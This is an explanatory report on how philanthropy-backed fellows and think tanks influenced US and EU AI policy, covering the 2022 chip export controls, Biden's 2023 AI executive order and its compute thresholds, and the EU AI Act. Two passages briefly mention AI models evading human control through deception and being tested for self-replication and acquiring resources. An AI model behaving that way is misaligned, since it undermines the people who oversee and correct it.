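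Outsiders can't easily find out who these people are. Since 1997 agencies have not had to send OPM their agreements, and in 2022 GAO, Congress's audit office, found that OPM did not know how often agencies used the scheme. OPM declined to collect more data because it thought new reporting rules would be burdensome, according to Federal Times' *Why aren’t more agencies using the personnel mobility program* (2022). The scheme covers much more than AI policy. The National Science Foundation alone sought money for 1,630 such positions in its 2025 budget.

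The Act's definitions in GovInfo's *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees* name bodies such as the Library of Congress, but not the offices of members or committees, although press accounts often say that the Act also covers fellows on Capitol Hill. Those offices take fellows under Congress's own ethics rules. The House allows an outside group to pay a fellow if the placement mainly benefits the fellow's education and gives special interests no undue advantage. The House Ethics Committee's *House Ethics Manual 2022 Edition* (2022) gives the example of a scientist on a drug company's payroll, who may join the Science Committee but may not work on bills that would directly benefit the company.

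The Senate has similar limits and also requires offices to report every quarter on fellows with outside pay (Senate Ethics Committee, 2021). Many offices did not comply. POGO checked 230 Senate placements from 2008 to 2018 listed in the alumni directory of the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) and found both required forms for only 30% of them. One fellow who received $60,000 from the American Nuclear Society worked on a 2016 energy bill that the society had endorsed.

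These rules are easier to apply to a company than to a philanthropist. A foundation that fears AI catastrophe may make no money from an AI law but care as much about its contents as a drug company does about a bill it can profit from. Much of the argument over the Horizon Institute is about whether this non-financial interest should count.

### The Horizon fellowship

In 2022 Open Philanthropy recommended $2,869,940 for a programme to place a first cohort of 15 fellows in AI and biosecurity policy. Ten went to think tanks, three to federal agencies and two to Senate offices. The consultants who ran the programme then set up the Horizon Institute for Public Service as a separate nonprofit to continue it.

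Horizon became controversial in October 2023, when Politico published Brendan Bordelon's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, was relying on three senators to help prepare AI legislation: Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young. Each had a Horizon fellow. So did Richard Blumenthal, who had just proposed requiring companies to have a licence to develop advanced AI. His fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Other current and former fellows worked for the House Science Committee, the Senate Commerce Committee, and the departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security.

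This was remarkable access for a programme barely a year old, but some fellows did little work on AI bills. Young's office said its fellow worked on biosecurity and had limited involvement in AI. The Senate Commerce Committee said its fellow had mostly worked on the CHIPS and Science Act, which subsidises chip factories and research. Heinrich's office said its fellow always worked under senior staff. Blumenthal's office would not say whether its fellow was helping with the licensing plan, which never became law.

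Critics also accused Horizon of choosing fellows for their beliefs. Its director, Remco Zwetsloot, told Bordelon that it does not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks. However, in August 2022, Open Philanthropy wrote that it would consider people who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks and in where technology might lead in the long run. It also said that the programme valued ideological diversity and did not expect any particular worldview. Open Philanthropy's *Technology Policy Fellowship*, the public call for applicants that year, asked for interest or expertise in the long-term effects of AI and biotechnology.

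Both accounts can be true, because a programme can take people who disagree about AI catastrophe while still drawing mostly from those who think the subject is worth a career. The biographies that Open Philanthropy published for the first 15 fellows suggest a mixed group. Three had worked at institutes with longtermist roots, such as the Future of Humanity Institute. Another had organised for Data for Black Lives, which helped hold a Capitol Hill briefing in 2023 on the harm existing AI does to civil rights. However, short biographies can leave out a great deal, and three in 15 is still a far higher share than among Washington staff in general.

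Horizon's defenders point to similar, older programmes. AAAS has placed fellows since 1973, and its more than 30 partner organisations select and pay their own fellows. TechCongress places technologists in congressional offices. In the closest parallel, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt used the Intergovernmental Personnel Act to fund staff in science offices under President Biden, according to Axios' *Scoop*. Horizon differed from AAAS at first in depending on a single funder with strong views on the subject its fellows covered.

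That dependence has since lessened. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which draws on tax filings, lists $30.1 million in grants to Horizon from 11 grantmakers between 2022 and 2024. Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, gave $11.8 million of that total, or 39%. Another $14 million came through two organisations that pass on other donors' money, so the original source is hard to trace.

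Horizon has also continued to operate since the change of president. By about autumn 2025 it had placed fellows with nine Republican and six Democratic congressional offices, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, had also taken fellows. By the end of 2025 Horizon's programmes had helped more than 150 people move into technology policy, according to its own annual review, quoted in Longterm Wiki's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* (2026).

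In 2026 it was recruiting fellows on salaries of $78,000 to more than $190,000, according to a Rutgers University notice. It had added a part-time programme for career changers and another that places experienced AI security specialists in executive offices as quickly as possible.

The lasting effect may come from the jobs fellows take afterwards. Over 90% of Horizon's alumni have gone on to full-time policy or government work, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career in Federal* (2026). This is in some tension with OPM's guidance that agencies should not use Intergovernmental Personnel Act assignments as a way to change careers. That guidance does not apply to fellows in Congress or at think tanks, and former fellows can apply for government jobs like anyone else.

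There is less evidence that fellows changed particular policies. According to Horizon's own profiles, one fellow supported export controls at the House Foreign Affairs Committee and another studied them at the Commerce Department. Senator Jim Banks, who had hosted a fellow, introduced the GAIN AI Act in 2025 to give American buyers priority for advanced chips. His office did not tell the Washington Examiner whether the fellow had worked on the act. Congress left it out of that year's final defence bill.

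### From CSET to the White House

Funders can also supply expertise through think tanks, whose staff brief officials and often become officials themselves. Open Philanthropy's biggest investment of this kind was the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, which it launched in January 2019 with $55 million over five years. Its founding director, Jason Matheny, had run IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research organisation.

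Reports such as The Hoya's *CSET Receives $42 Million Grant, Set to Self-Fund Through 2025* usually put the next major grant, in 2021, at $42 million. Open Philanthropy's own records list $38.92 million in August 2021, on top of $8 million that January. According to those records, the two grants brought its total funding for CSET to about $102 million in less than three years. CSET's other donors gave much less. The Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University* records $2 million for CSET's programme on AI and cybersecurity, which Ben Buchanan directed.

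Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* explains that the funder wanted the first grant to help officials get good advice before governments began making major decisions about AI. One of CSET's stated goals was to prepare its staff and students for key policy roles, so it planned from the start to move people into government. But the funder worried that CSET might bring on regulation too early. Open Philanthropy also thought that national security officials already cared too much about technological superiority, and that pursuing it single-mindedly could make accidents and arms races more likely.

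Matheny joined the Biden White House in March 2021 and brought in Buchanan, a member of CSET's founding team. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) describes the terms of his assignment, based on records obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. Buchanan came on loan from Georgetown under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act to help develop the administration's AI policy. Georgetown kept paying his salary and benefits, and the government reimbursed it every month.

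Taxpayers therefore paid for Buchanan's time in government. Open Philanthropy had helped fund the institution that employed him, which indirectly helped build the reputation that made him an obvious person to hire. This is real influence, but it is less direct than paying an official's salary. Buchanan told the Washington Examiner that he had followed all ethics rules and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". He also pointed out that President Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts.

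Both men have a documented tie as defined here, because they had worked for a grantee of a longtermist funder. Matheny's link is closer. Open Philanthropy wrote in 2019 that he broadly shared its interest in doing as much good as possible at the lowest cost, and Bordelon calls him a luminary of effective altruism. Buchanan worked mostly on cybersecurity and statecraft, and he told the Washington Examiner that his aim was to keep the United States ahead of China while making AI safe.

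### Did CSET produce the chip controls?

On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced chips to China. Sellers now needed a licence, which officials would normally refuse, for any chip that exceeded limits on both computing performance and the speed of data exchange with other chips. Fast connections matter because training a large AI model takes thousands of chips working together. The limit on data exchange was 600 gigabytes a second, exactly the link speed of Nvidia's A100, then a standard chip for AI training, so officials seem to have set it with that chip in mind.

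The rule also covered equipment for Chinese factories that make advanced processors and memory chips, and it barred Americans from helping those factories without a licence. The government cited China's military, weapons programmes and surveillance of its own people as reasons for the rule, and did not cite human extinction or the far future.

Jacobin's *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China* argues that the controls gave "every indication of being carefully directed" by CSET. Its main evidence is that former CSET staff held senior White House posts and had already written about using export controls to slow China's progress in AI. The news site Semafor has called Buchanan a key architect of the chip restrictions.

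CSET's publications support part of this claim. In 2020 Buchanan described AI as the product of data, algorithms and computing power, and discussed export controls as a way to affect computing power. Saif Khan, who wrote much of CSET's work on chips, later joined the staff of the National Security Council. In a 2020 paper for the Brookings Institution, Khan and his CSET colleague Carrick Flynn urged the United States and its allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another think tank that received Open Philanthropy grants, had recommended joint controls on such equipment in 2019.

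The 2022 rule matches Khan and Flynn's proposal much more closely on chipmaking equipment than on chips. They wanted China to remain dependent on democracies for advanced chips, as the title of their paper said. They proposed withholding the equipment but still selling China most chips, so that democracies could cut off buyers who misused them. A broad ban on selling China the best AI chips gives up much of that leverage. If CSET's alumni did design the 2022 rule, they went well beyond what two of its leading authors on the subject had proposed.

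American policy towards China was also heading this way before CSET existed. In 2015 the Obama administration stopped Intel from supplying chips for Chinese supercomputers. The first Trump administration restricted sales to Huawei in 2019, pressed the Netherlands to block exports of the most advanced chipmaking machines, and added SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, to its trade blacklist in 2020. In April 2021 two Republicans, Representative Michael McCaul and Senator Tom Cotton, asked the Biden administration to extend the Huawei restrictions to every Chinese company designing advanced chips.

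In March 2021, a commission that Congress had set up to study AI and national security also called for tighter equipment controls. Schmidt chaired it and Matheny was a member, so it was not wholly separate from CSET. But its other members included executives from Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and Google. The commission wanted the United States to stay at least two generations ahead of China in chipmaking. In September 2022, three weeks before the rule came out, the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, announced the more ambitious aim of keeping "as large of a lead as possible".

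The timing rules out some of the other organizations that might have influenced the controls. Horizon's first fellows started in the summer of 2022, and none of them worked at the Commerce Department. Matheny left the White House that summer and then became chief executive of RAND, but RAND did not receive its large Open Philanthropy grants for AI and biosecurity until 2023. *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, 2023) traces several new groups to the effective altruism movement, including the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, which began publishing only in September 2023.

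The United States would very probably have tightened its chip controls in the early 2020s without CSET. CSET's former staff more plausibly affected how the controls worked, especially the decision to restrict exports of AI training chips to a whole country instead of blacklisting one company at a time. Japan and the Netherlands adopted related equipment controls in 2023 under US pressure, so their decisions are not independent evidence for or against CSET's influence.

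Longtermism is even harder to credit for the controls. A longtermist might welcome them because they make it easier to govern the most powerful AI systems, or oppose them because they could speed up an arms race. Open Philanthropy had given the risk of an arms race as a reason for funding CSET. Most supporters of the controls simply wanted the United States to stay ahead of China.

The evidence of influence is better for a later version of the rule. Nvidia had responded to the 2022 rule by selling China a chip with a slower link, and in October 2023 the Commerce Department closed that loophole by dropping the link-speed test. That month Matheny told RAND staff that the organisation's analyses had "informed new export controls", according to the Washington Examiner. He presumably meant this revision. The claim deserves some caution because Matheny was describing his own organisation's success.

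### What happened to the controls

The Washington Examiner's 2026 article credits Buchanan with a role in restricting chip exports to China and then says that the Trump administration rescinded "the rule". This conflates two rules. In May 2025, the administration dropped the "AI diffusion" rule, which Biden's Commerce Department had issued in January 2025, a week before he left office. That rule, which Anthropic had supported, would have capped exports of AI chips to most of the world, including many friendly countries. Dropping it left the 2022 controls on China in force.

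President Trump has since loosened those controls in other ways. In the summer of 2025 his administration agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H20, a weaker chip that it had blocked in April, in return for 15% of the revenue. In December he said that Nvidia could also sell the far more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the government taking 25%. The Commerce Department changed its policy accordingly in January 2026. It still required licences, but it replaced the presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for chips up to about the level of the H200. Nvidia's best chips were still above that limit.

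Many AI safety advocates opposed these changes, as did China hawks in both parties. If the network of fellows and think tanks had been as powerful as its critics say, it should have been able to defend a policy that so many other people in Washington supported.

### Senator Cruz's letters

Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, took up the complaint about fellows in July 2024, writing to the Commerce and Transportation Departments, the Federal Trade Commission and the National Science Foundation. Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had given agencies more than 100 tasks, and Cruz wanted to know how they had met its early deadlines after hiring only 150 people for AI roles. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries of Biden Admin* suggests that outside groups may have supplied the staff through the Intergovernmental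 Personnel Act.

In the letters, Cruz named Schmidt and Moskovitz. Citing a New York Post report, he said that Moskovitz was paying fellows at the National Security Council and the departments of Defense and Commerce. He concluded that large AI companies were shaping policy "from the inside", but examples of two philanthropists' giving can't support so broad a claim. In his letter to the science foundation, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published in full, he reasonably asked for the name, duties and written agreement of everyone on loan there. Without such lists, nobody can tell how many officials longtermist donors were paying for.

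Cruz gave the agencies two weeks to reply. Axios predicted a lengthy investigation if Republicans won the Senate, which they did that November. Cruz became chairman of the committee in January 2025, but the same month Trump revoked the executive order that had prompted the letters. Cruz's office did not respond when the Washington Examiner asked about the subject in April 2026. The letters contain questions and allegations but do not establish that any fellow broke a rule.

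In November 2024 Cruz asked Attorney General Merrick Garland to investigate whether GovAI, the British research centre that began at the Future of Humanity Institute, had broken the Foreign Agents Registration Act. The act requires people who do political work in the United States for a foreign principal to register. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy*, GovAI's staff had lobbied policymakers in Washington, commented on federal proposals and spoken at a Senate forum. GovAI was also about to host a conference in San Francisco with the British government's AI Safety Institute.

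Cruz's legal argument was weak. He described GovAI as the foreign principal and said it should register, but the Act requires whoever acts for the principal in the United States to register, which might have meant GovAI's American branch or individual employees. Garland had only two months left in office, and in February 2025 the new attorney general, Pam Bondi, limited criminal charges under the Act to conduct resembling traditional espionage by foreign governments. After that, a research centre that openly publishes its advice was very unlikely to be prosecuted.

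In his letter, Cruz also misread GovAI's aims. He presented the centre as a vehicle for left-wing social policy because it lists unemployment and inequality among the risks of AI, although its roots are in research on catastrophic risk. His most useful evidence was a draft guide from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, on preventing the misuse of powerful AI models. The draft cited GovAI several times, which shows that officials were reading its work. There is no comparable evidence for most of the fellows.

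## President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI

The role of the RAND Corporation, the think tank Matheny has run since 2022, is much better documented. In October 2023 Matheny told RAND's staff that it had helped the White House prepare an executive order on AI. President Biden signed it days later, on 30 October, as Executive Order 14110. Critics of longtermism now cite the order more often than any other example of the movement's influence.

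An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies. It needs no vote in Congress, but it must rest on powers the president has under the Constitution or existing law. A later president can cancel it, also without a vote in Congress.

### What the order required

The order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), is 36 pages long. The argument about longtermism concerns only a few of its pages, mostly in section 4.2, which required the Commerce Department to make companies report on their most powerful models.

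The duty covered "dual-use foundation models", meaning general-purpose models that have at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and could seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. The order gave three examples: a model might make it much easier for non-experts to build biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, find and exploit software flaws automatically, or evade human control "through means of deception or obfuscation". Only the last example resembles the takeover scenario longtermists describe.

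Any company developing such a model, or planning to, had to tell the government about its training runs and how it protected them from intruders. It also had to report the results of safety tests and who held the model's weights, the trained parameter values needed to copy it. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report their location and computing power. The order also directed the Commerce Department to draft rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who rented computers to train large models.

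Biden compelled the companies' reports under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the government demand information from industry when it assesses what the country can produce for its defence. Some Republicans and business groups called this an abuse of a wartime law. A company had to report alarming test results, but nothing in section 4.2 stopped it from releasing the model.

Section 4.4 of the order dealt with biosecurity. Laboratories can buy custom-made DNA from commercial suppliers, and an attacker might do the same to build a dangerous virus. The order directed the White House science office to write a framework for screening these purchases. Agencies that fund life-science research then had to require their grantees to buy only from suppliers that followed the framework. Buyers without federal funding could still use suppliers that did no screening.

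### How a compute threshold works

Until the Commerce Department set a better criterion, the order applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if it was trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. The order used computation as the criterion because officials can estimate it before training, when they cannot yet know how dangerous the model will be.

A standard rule of thumb multiplies the number of parameters by the amount of training text, and then by six. For each word or word-piece, every parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes its prediction, and about four more when the training program works out how to correct it. Take a model with 1 trillion parameters that trains on 15 trillion words or word-pieces:

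6 × 10¹² × (15 × 10¹²) = 9 × 10²⁵ operations.

This is just under the limit, so the developer would not have to report anything. With 17 trillion word-pieces, the total rises to 1.02 × 10²⁶ and the developer would have to report. A common criticism of such thresholds is that they treat the two models differently even though they would be about equally dangerous. The thresholds also become outdated as better methods let developers reach the same ability with less computation. The order told the Commerce Department to update the figures regularly.

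The threshold targeted future models. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts GPT-4 and its closest rivals at around 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold.

The threshold for clusters was a theoretical capacity of 10²⁰ operations a second in a single data centre. At full speed, such a cluster would perform 10²⁶ operations in a million seconds, or less than 12 days. Real clusters usually run at less than half their theoretical speed, so a month is a more realistic estimate. Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip at the time, performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second in the number format then standard for training, so a company would have needed about 100,000 of them to reach the threshold.

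### The evidence about RAND

Brendan Bordelon of Politico revealed RAND's role on 15 December 2023, after obtaining a recording of an internal meeting. Ted Cruz cited the report nine months later in a letter to Matheny (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). According to the letter, Politico found that Jeff Alstott, a senior information scientist at RAND, and some colleagues had given the White House "substantial" written drafts and worked on section 4 in particular. A RAND spokesperson described the work more modestly, as initial recommendations for some provisions.

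Before joining RAND, Alstott worked on technology at the National Security Council and the White House science office, so he was advising an administration he had recently served. Bordelon calls him a well-known effective altruist.

Alstott had also been promoting a more ambitious plan to license advanced AI and "constrain the proliferation" of advanced systems. On 19 April 2023 he emailed a detailed proposal to several people at the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations set up by the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar. According to *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, Alstott said that about 40 congressional staff from both parties had already seen it. He stressed that it was not a RAND report and asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND confirmed the email and said the document was not yet final. Think tanks often circulate unfinished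 drafts, but outsiders who had not seen this one could not challenge it.

In *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI*, Matheny (2023) publicly asked senators on 8 March to consider tracking where powerful computing hardware went and what people used it for. He also suggested a regulatory framework for AI and more spending on biosecurity. On 22 June, in *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, Matheny (2023) asked Congress to make companies report large clusters, large models and training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations, the same number that appeared in Biden's order four months later.

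### Open Philanthropy's gifts

Open Philanthropy made three large gifts to RAND in 2023, all for Matheny to spend at his discretion.

| Gift | Amount | What Matheny used it for |
|---|---|---|
| April | $5.5 million | Training in technology policy, and a fund for research on emerging technology and security |
| May | $10 million or $14 million | Biosecurity research and training |
| October | $10.5 million | The same two purposes as in April, plus RAND's graduate school and a centre for research on China |

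Politico gave the lower figure for the biosecurity gift, while Open Philanthropy lists $14 million. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* (2023) gives the October date. Together the gifts totalled between $26 million and $30 million, while RAND took in well over $300 million a year, mostly from government. Later gifts were smaller, including $6 million from Open Philanthropy for RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center.

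RAND's spokesman, Jeffrey Hiday, said that strict rules prevent any funder from influencing its analysis and that the money had no bearing on its recommendations about AI. The dates partly support him, because Matheny had called for tracking hardware in March, before the first of these gifts, so they cannot have given him the idea. However, CSET had depended on Open Philanthropy when Matheny ran it, and Open Philanthropy gave his record there and in the White House as a reason for the April gift, so it already knew the views of the person it was backing. The money may still have mattered a good deal, because it let Matheny hire and train people to work on the subjects that he and his funder both cared about.

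Schreckinger (2023), in *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy*, summarised Bordelon's finding that some RAND employees worried it had become a vehicle for putting effective altruists' ideas into policy. Bordelon said in the accompanying interview that Open Philanthropy usually asked for little beyond a focus on a particular area, but that its generosity made other experts in Washington reluctant to criticise that focus publicly. If he is right, a funder could narrow the debate without telling grantees what to conclude.

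Matheny had a second possible conflict of interest. In September 2023 he became one of five members of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board. RAND said that it had reviewed the role and that he had no financial stake. He left the trust in December 2023, though Cruz's letter still described him as a member in September 2024.

### Comparing the proposals with the order

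Cruz also asserts in his letter that the order "captures all six" of the recommendations Alstott made to a Senate subcommittee on 19 September 2023. The table compares those recommendations, from *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (Alstott 2023), with what the order did.

| Alstott's request | Biden's order |
|---|---|
| Clusters of more than about 10,000 advanced chips: report them, secure them and check the identity of anyone using them for a very large computation | Reports only, and only for clusters about ten times larger; identity checks planned for foreign cloud customers |
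| Compulsory security against theft for models above 10²⁶ operations | Developers report what security they have |
| Independent safety assessments, with power to hold back unsafe models | Developers report their own test results; no power to hold a model back |
| A legal safe harbour for sharing safety problems | None |
| Identity checks on customers who buy synthetic DNA or the machines that make it | A screening framework, binding through research grants |
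| Compulsory screening of synthetic DNA longer than about 50 base pairs | The same framework, with no length in the order |

The order covered five of Alstott's six subjects but granted none of his requests in full. Where he wanted companies to meet a standard, the order mostly required them to describe what they were doing. Matheny's June testimony is closer to the order because he also asked mainly for reports, but he wanted them from anyone with more than 1,000 AI chips, about a hundredth of the number needed to reach the order's threshold.

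The order's 10²⁶ threshold is the best textual evidence of RAND's influence. Matheny proposed the number publicly well before the order, and it wasn't an inevitable choice, since 10²⁵ or 10²⁷ would have been just as round. But by July, researchers at GovAI and some of the AI companies were also suggesting 10²⁶ as a possible threshold, so it probably came from a small circle of specialists who read one another's drafts. The circle included RAND and several other Open Philanthropy grantees.

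Licensing was the biggest thing RAND's leaders sought but did not get. Matheny did not ask for it in his written testimony in June, but in August he wrote in the Washington Post that a regulator could "track and license" large concentrations of AI chips, according to GlobeSt's *A Roadmap for Regulating Generative AI* (2023). He also wanted a regulator or an outside evaluator to review models before release. CNAS, another grantee, went further in some respects. In a July submission to the government, it urged Congress to create a regulator for frontier AI with power to enforce minimum standards (CNAS, 2023).

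The companies were divided on licensing. OpenAI's Sam Altman had called for licences, while Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in June that licensing "looks like picking winners". In January 2024 Gregory Smith (2024) was still arguing for it in Lawfare. Biden could hardly have created a general licensing system without a new law, so its absence is weak evidence of how much officials listened to RAND. The cluster threshold is better evidence, because Biden could have set it at Alstott's level and officials chose a much looser one.

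### What else could explain the order

Section 4.2 also grew out of the White House's talks with AI companies, which people arguing over RAND tend to leave out. In May 2023 the White House called in the chief executives of OpenAI, Alphabet, Microsoft and Anthropic and told them to return in a month with ideas for rules. In July seven companies signed voluntary commitments to test their models for dangerous abilities, protect the models' weights and share information about risks.

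The order turned parts of this into a legal duty to report. Until NIST, the federal standards agency, issued testing guidance, developers had to report any test results on four dangers: biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of tools to affect real or virtual events, and self-replication. The July commitments had listed nearly the same dangers in the same order. Neither Alstott's testimony nor Matheny's mentioned self-replication.

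Longtermists may still have influenced this list. Before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI let a nonprofit founded by Paul Christiano, a former adviser to Open Philanthropy, test whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources. If the idea reached the order through the companies, some longtermist influence came from technical work rather than lobbying.

Bruce Reed, the Biden deputy chief of staff in charge of the order, had other worries. He had spent years campaigning against social media's harm to children and had helped negotiate California's 2018 privacy law. According to Politico's profile, *The Man Behind Biden’s Sweeping AI Order*, a meeting in spring 2023 with Tristan Harris, a former Google design ethicist, strengthened his belief that AI would shake American life. Harris's group warned him about software that could instantly exploit flaws in code and imitate a voice from three seconds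 of speech. Reed said that voice cloning kept him up at night. The White House worried about home-made biological weapons, he said, but was "just as worried about what scammers can do".

Reed chaired meetings on AI three times a week. Regular attendees included the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, and the heads of the White House's economic and science offices. Security officials worried about Chinese and Russian military AI, while economic officials worried that rules would hold back American companies. A draft from RAND would have had to satisfy all of them. This may be why the reporting requirements were weaker than Alstott wanted, though there is no public account of how officials edited the section.

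The national security staff had some ties to RAND's network. Ben Buchanan, whom Matheny had brought in from CSET, was by then the White House's special adviser on AI. But some of the security provisions built on earlier policies. The clause on foreign cloud customers extended an order that Trump had signed on 19 January 2021 to stop foreign hackers from renting American servers anonymously. The government had also published guidance on screening synthetic DNA in 2010. Two weeks before Biden signed the order, the health department issued a new version that recommended screening sequences as short as 50 units by October 2026, so Alstott's figure of 50 base pairs was already in official guidance.

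Most of the order told agencies to address problems unrelated to extinction, such as harmful surveillance of workers, discrimination in housing and hiring, and threats to privacy. Much of this built on the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which Reed had overseen in 2022 and which dealt with algorithms already in use. Civil rights advocates had feared that talk of future catastrophe would crowd out these concerns. Alexandra Reeve Givens, who runs the Center for Democracy & Technology, pushed to prevent that, and told Politico that her organisation was "thrilled" with the result.

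Biden would almost certainly have issued an order on AI in 2023 without RAND, and it would probably have included some form of safety testing. RAND's staff very likely affected how section 4.2 worked, especially its use of a computation threshold to decide who had to report. They had documented ties to effective altruism and to its largest funder. But many national security specialists with no interest in the far future also wanted what RAND's staff recommended, which was to know who was building the most powerful systems and whether anyone could steal them.

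### The House letter about NIST

The order gave NIST much of the work on testing. Two days after Biden signed it, the administration announced a new AI Safety Institute at the agency for this. NIST had little money and needed outside help. The day after the announcement, it told staff of the House Science Committee that it intended to give research grants to two outside groups, apparently without a competition.

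On 14 December 2023, the day before Bordelon's report on RAND, six leaders of the committee wrote to NIST's director to complain that NIST had not mentioned the planned grants at a public session in November or a briefing in December. The Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee's *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (2023) names them as three Republicans, Frank Lucas, Mike Collins and Jay Obernolte, and three Democrats, Zoe Lofgren, Haley Stevens and Valerie Foushee. They also said that outside groups studying AI safety often "hide behind secrecy" and fail to provide evidence for their claims.

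The letter did not name either group. Politico's *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank* identified one as RAND, citing an unnamed AI researcher and an unnamed policy specialist at a large technology company. NIST replied that it was exploring a competitive process and had made no decisions. It would not say whether it had planned to work with RAND.

A footnote in the letter cited a recent RAND report on AI and biological weapons as an example of research that had not gone through academic peer review. The criticism was fair, because RAND's leaders were making strong claims on the subject. Alstott had told senators in September that existing models could help attackers design and carry out an attack that would cause a pandemic. In January 2024 RAND published an experiment in which teams planned biological attacks, some with a language model and some with only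 the internet. The plans made with a model were not measurably more viable. The result applied only to the models of 2023, which were the ones Alstott had described.

The signatories objected to how NIST chose its partners and to the quality of the research, not to the new institute's existence. Two months later, Stevens and Obernolte led a request, also signed by Lofgren, for an extra $10 million for the institute, according to the Office of Rep. Haley Stevens' *Stevens and Obernolte Request Additional $10 Million to Secure U.S. AI Leadership* (2024).

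### Revocation, and what survived

Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term (*15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*). Republicans had promised this in their platform the previous summer, saying the order hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas". On 23 January, Trump signed another order that told officials to find and undo anything done under Biden's order that stood in the way of American leadership in AI.

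The order was revoked in January 2025, before its reporting requirements had much effect. The Commerce Department had started collecting information from developers by January 2024, and that September it proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports. It had not finished that rule or its proposed rule on foreign cloud customers when Biden left office. The first released models that outside analysts put clearly above 10²⁶ operations, such as xAI's Grok 3, appeared in February 2025.

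Other parts of the order lasted longer. Agencies had already completed most of their tasks, some with help from Horizon fellows, and NIST's published guidance remained available. In May 2025 Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the White House science office's 2024 framework for screening synthetic DNA, and called for stronger enforcement. The AI Safety Institute was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025 and continued to test companies' models.

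Trump later returned to one of the ideas behind section 4.2. Hecht, Barron and Teo (2026) report in their newsletter *AI* that on 2 June 2026 he signed Executive Order 14409, which set up government review of advanced models before release. Participation is voluntary, so in this respect the order is weaker than the reporting rules he had revoked. The 10²⁶ threshold also remained in use after Biden's order was revoked, because lawmakers in California and New York used it in their own AI bills.

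## The EU AI Act and the British AI safety summit

The European Union also uses training computation to identify the most powerful AI models, but its rules are part of a law, the AI Act, which no single leader can revoke. Groups with longtermist roots were trying to shape that law by August 2021, more than two years before Biden signed his order. In Britain, where there was no bill to amend, people with ties to effective altruism advised the government and took jobs in a new public body that tests AI models.

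### General-purpose models before ChatGPT

The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, published its proposal for the AI Act in April 2021. The draft would have banned a few uses of AI, set strict requirements for "high-risk" uses such as hiring, and left most others alone. A general-purpose model has no single intended use, so the draft effectively exempted its developer from several requirements, according to the Mozilla Foundation. A small firm selling a hiring tool built on OpenAI's GPT-3 would have had to comply, while OpenAI would have been mostly exempt.

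That August, the Future of Life Institute published its *FLI Position Paper on the EU AI Act*, and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which Jaan Tallinn had co-founded, also published a response. Clarke, Whittlestone and colleagues (2021) welcomed the Commission's plan in *Submission of Feedback to the European Commission’s Proposal for a Regulation*.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) went much further in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT was released. Its *Recommendations for a Future-Proof AI Act* (2022) contained draft articles that would require developers of general-purpose AI to assess foreseeable misuse, register their systems and pass an outside inspection before selling them. FLI supported these rules with arguments that did not depend on concern for the far future. It argued that a flaw in one of these systems, such as bias against Muslims, could spread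 to every product built on it, and that large American developers could bear the costs more easily than small European firms.

An EU law needs the agreement of the elected Parliament and of the Council, where national governments sit. The Council's text of late 2022 put the rules in new Articles 4a to 4c, as FLI had, and defined general-purpose AI with nearly the same list of functions, from image recognition to translation. FLI had borrowed that list from the Council, which had included it in a draft of November 2021. FLI also acknowledged that Axel Voss, a German conservative in the Parliament, had suggested a version of its definition.

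The Council gave FLI less than it wanted on substance. It left the detailed requirements for the Commission to settle later and let developers check their own compliance.

FLI had plenty of allies with no longtermist ties. In *The EU AI law will not be future-proof* (2022), Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties and Risto Uuk of FLI argued that the Council's first draft article on general-purpose AI failed to address the harms. In October 2022, FLI published a letter in which ten civil society groups, including the digital rights network EDRi, called for duties on developers (Open Future, *Future of Life Institute open letter for the inclusion of GPAI*, 2022). Timnit Gebru, who had condemned FLI's pause letter, helped lead a 2023 policy brief with much the same demand, according to the AI Now Institute.

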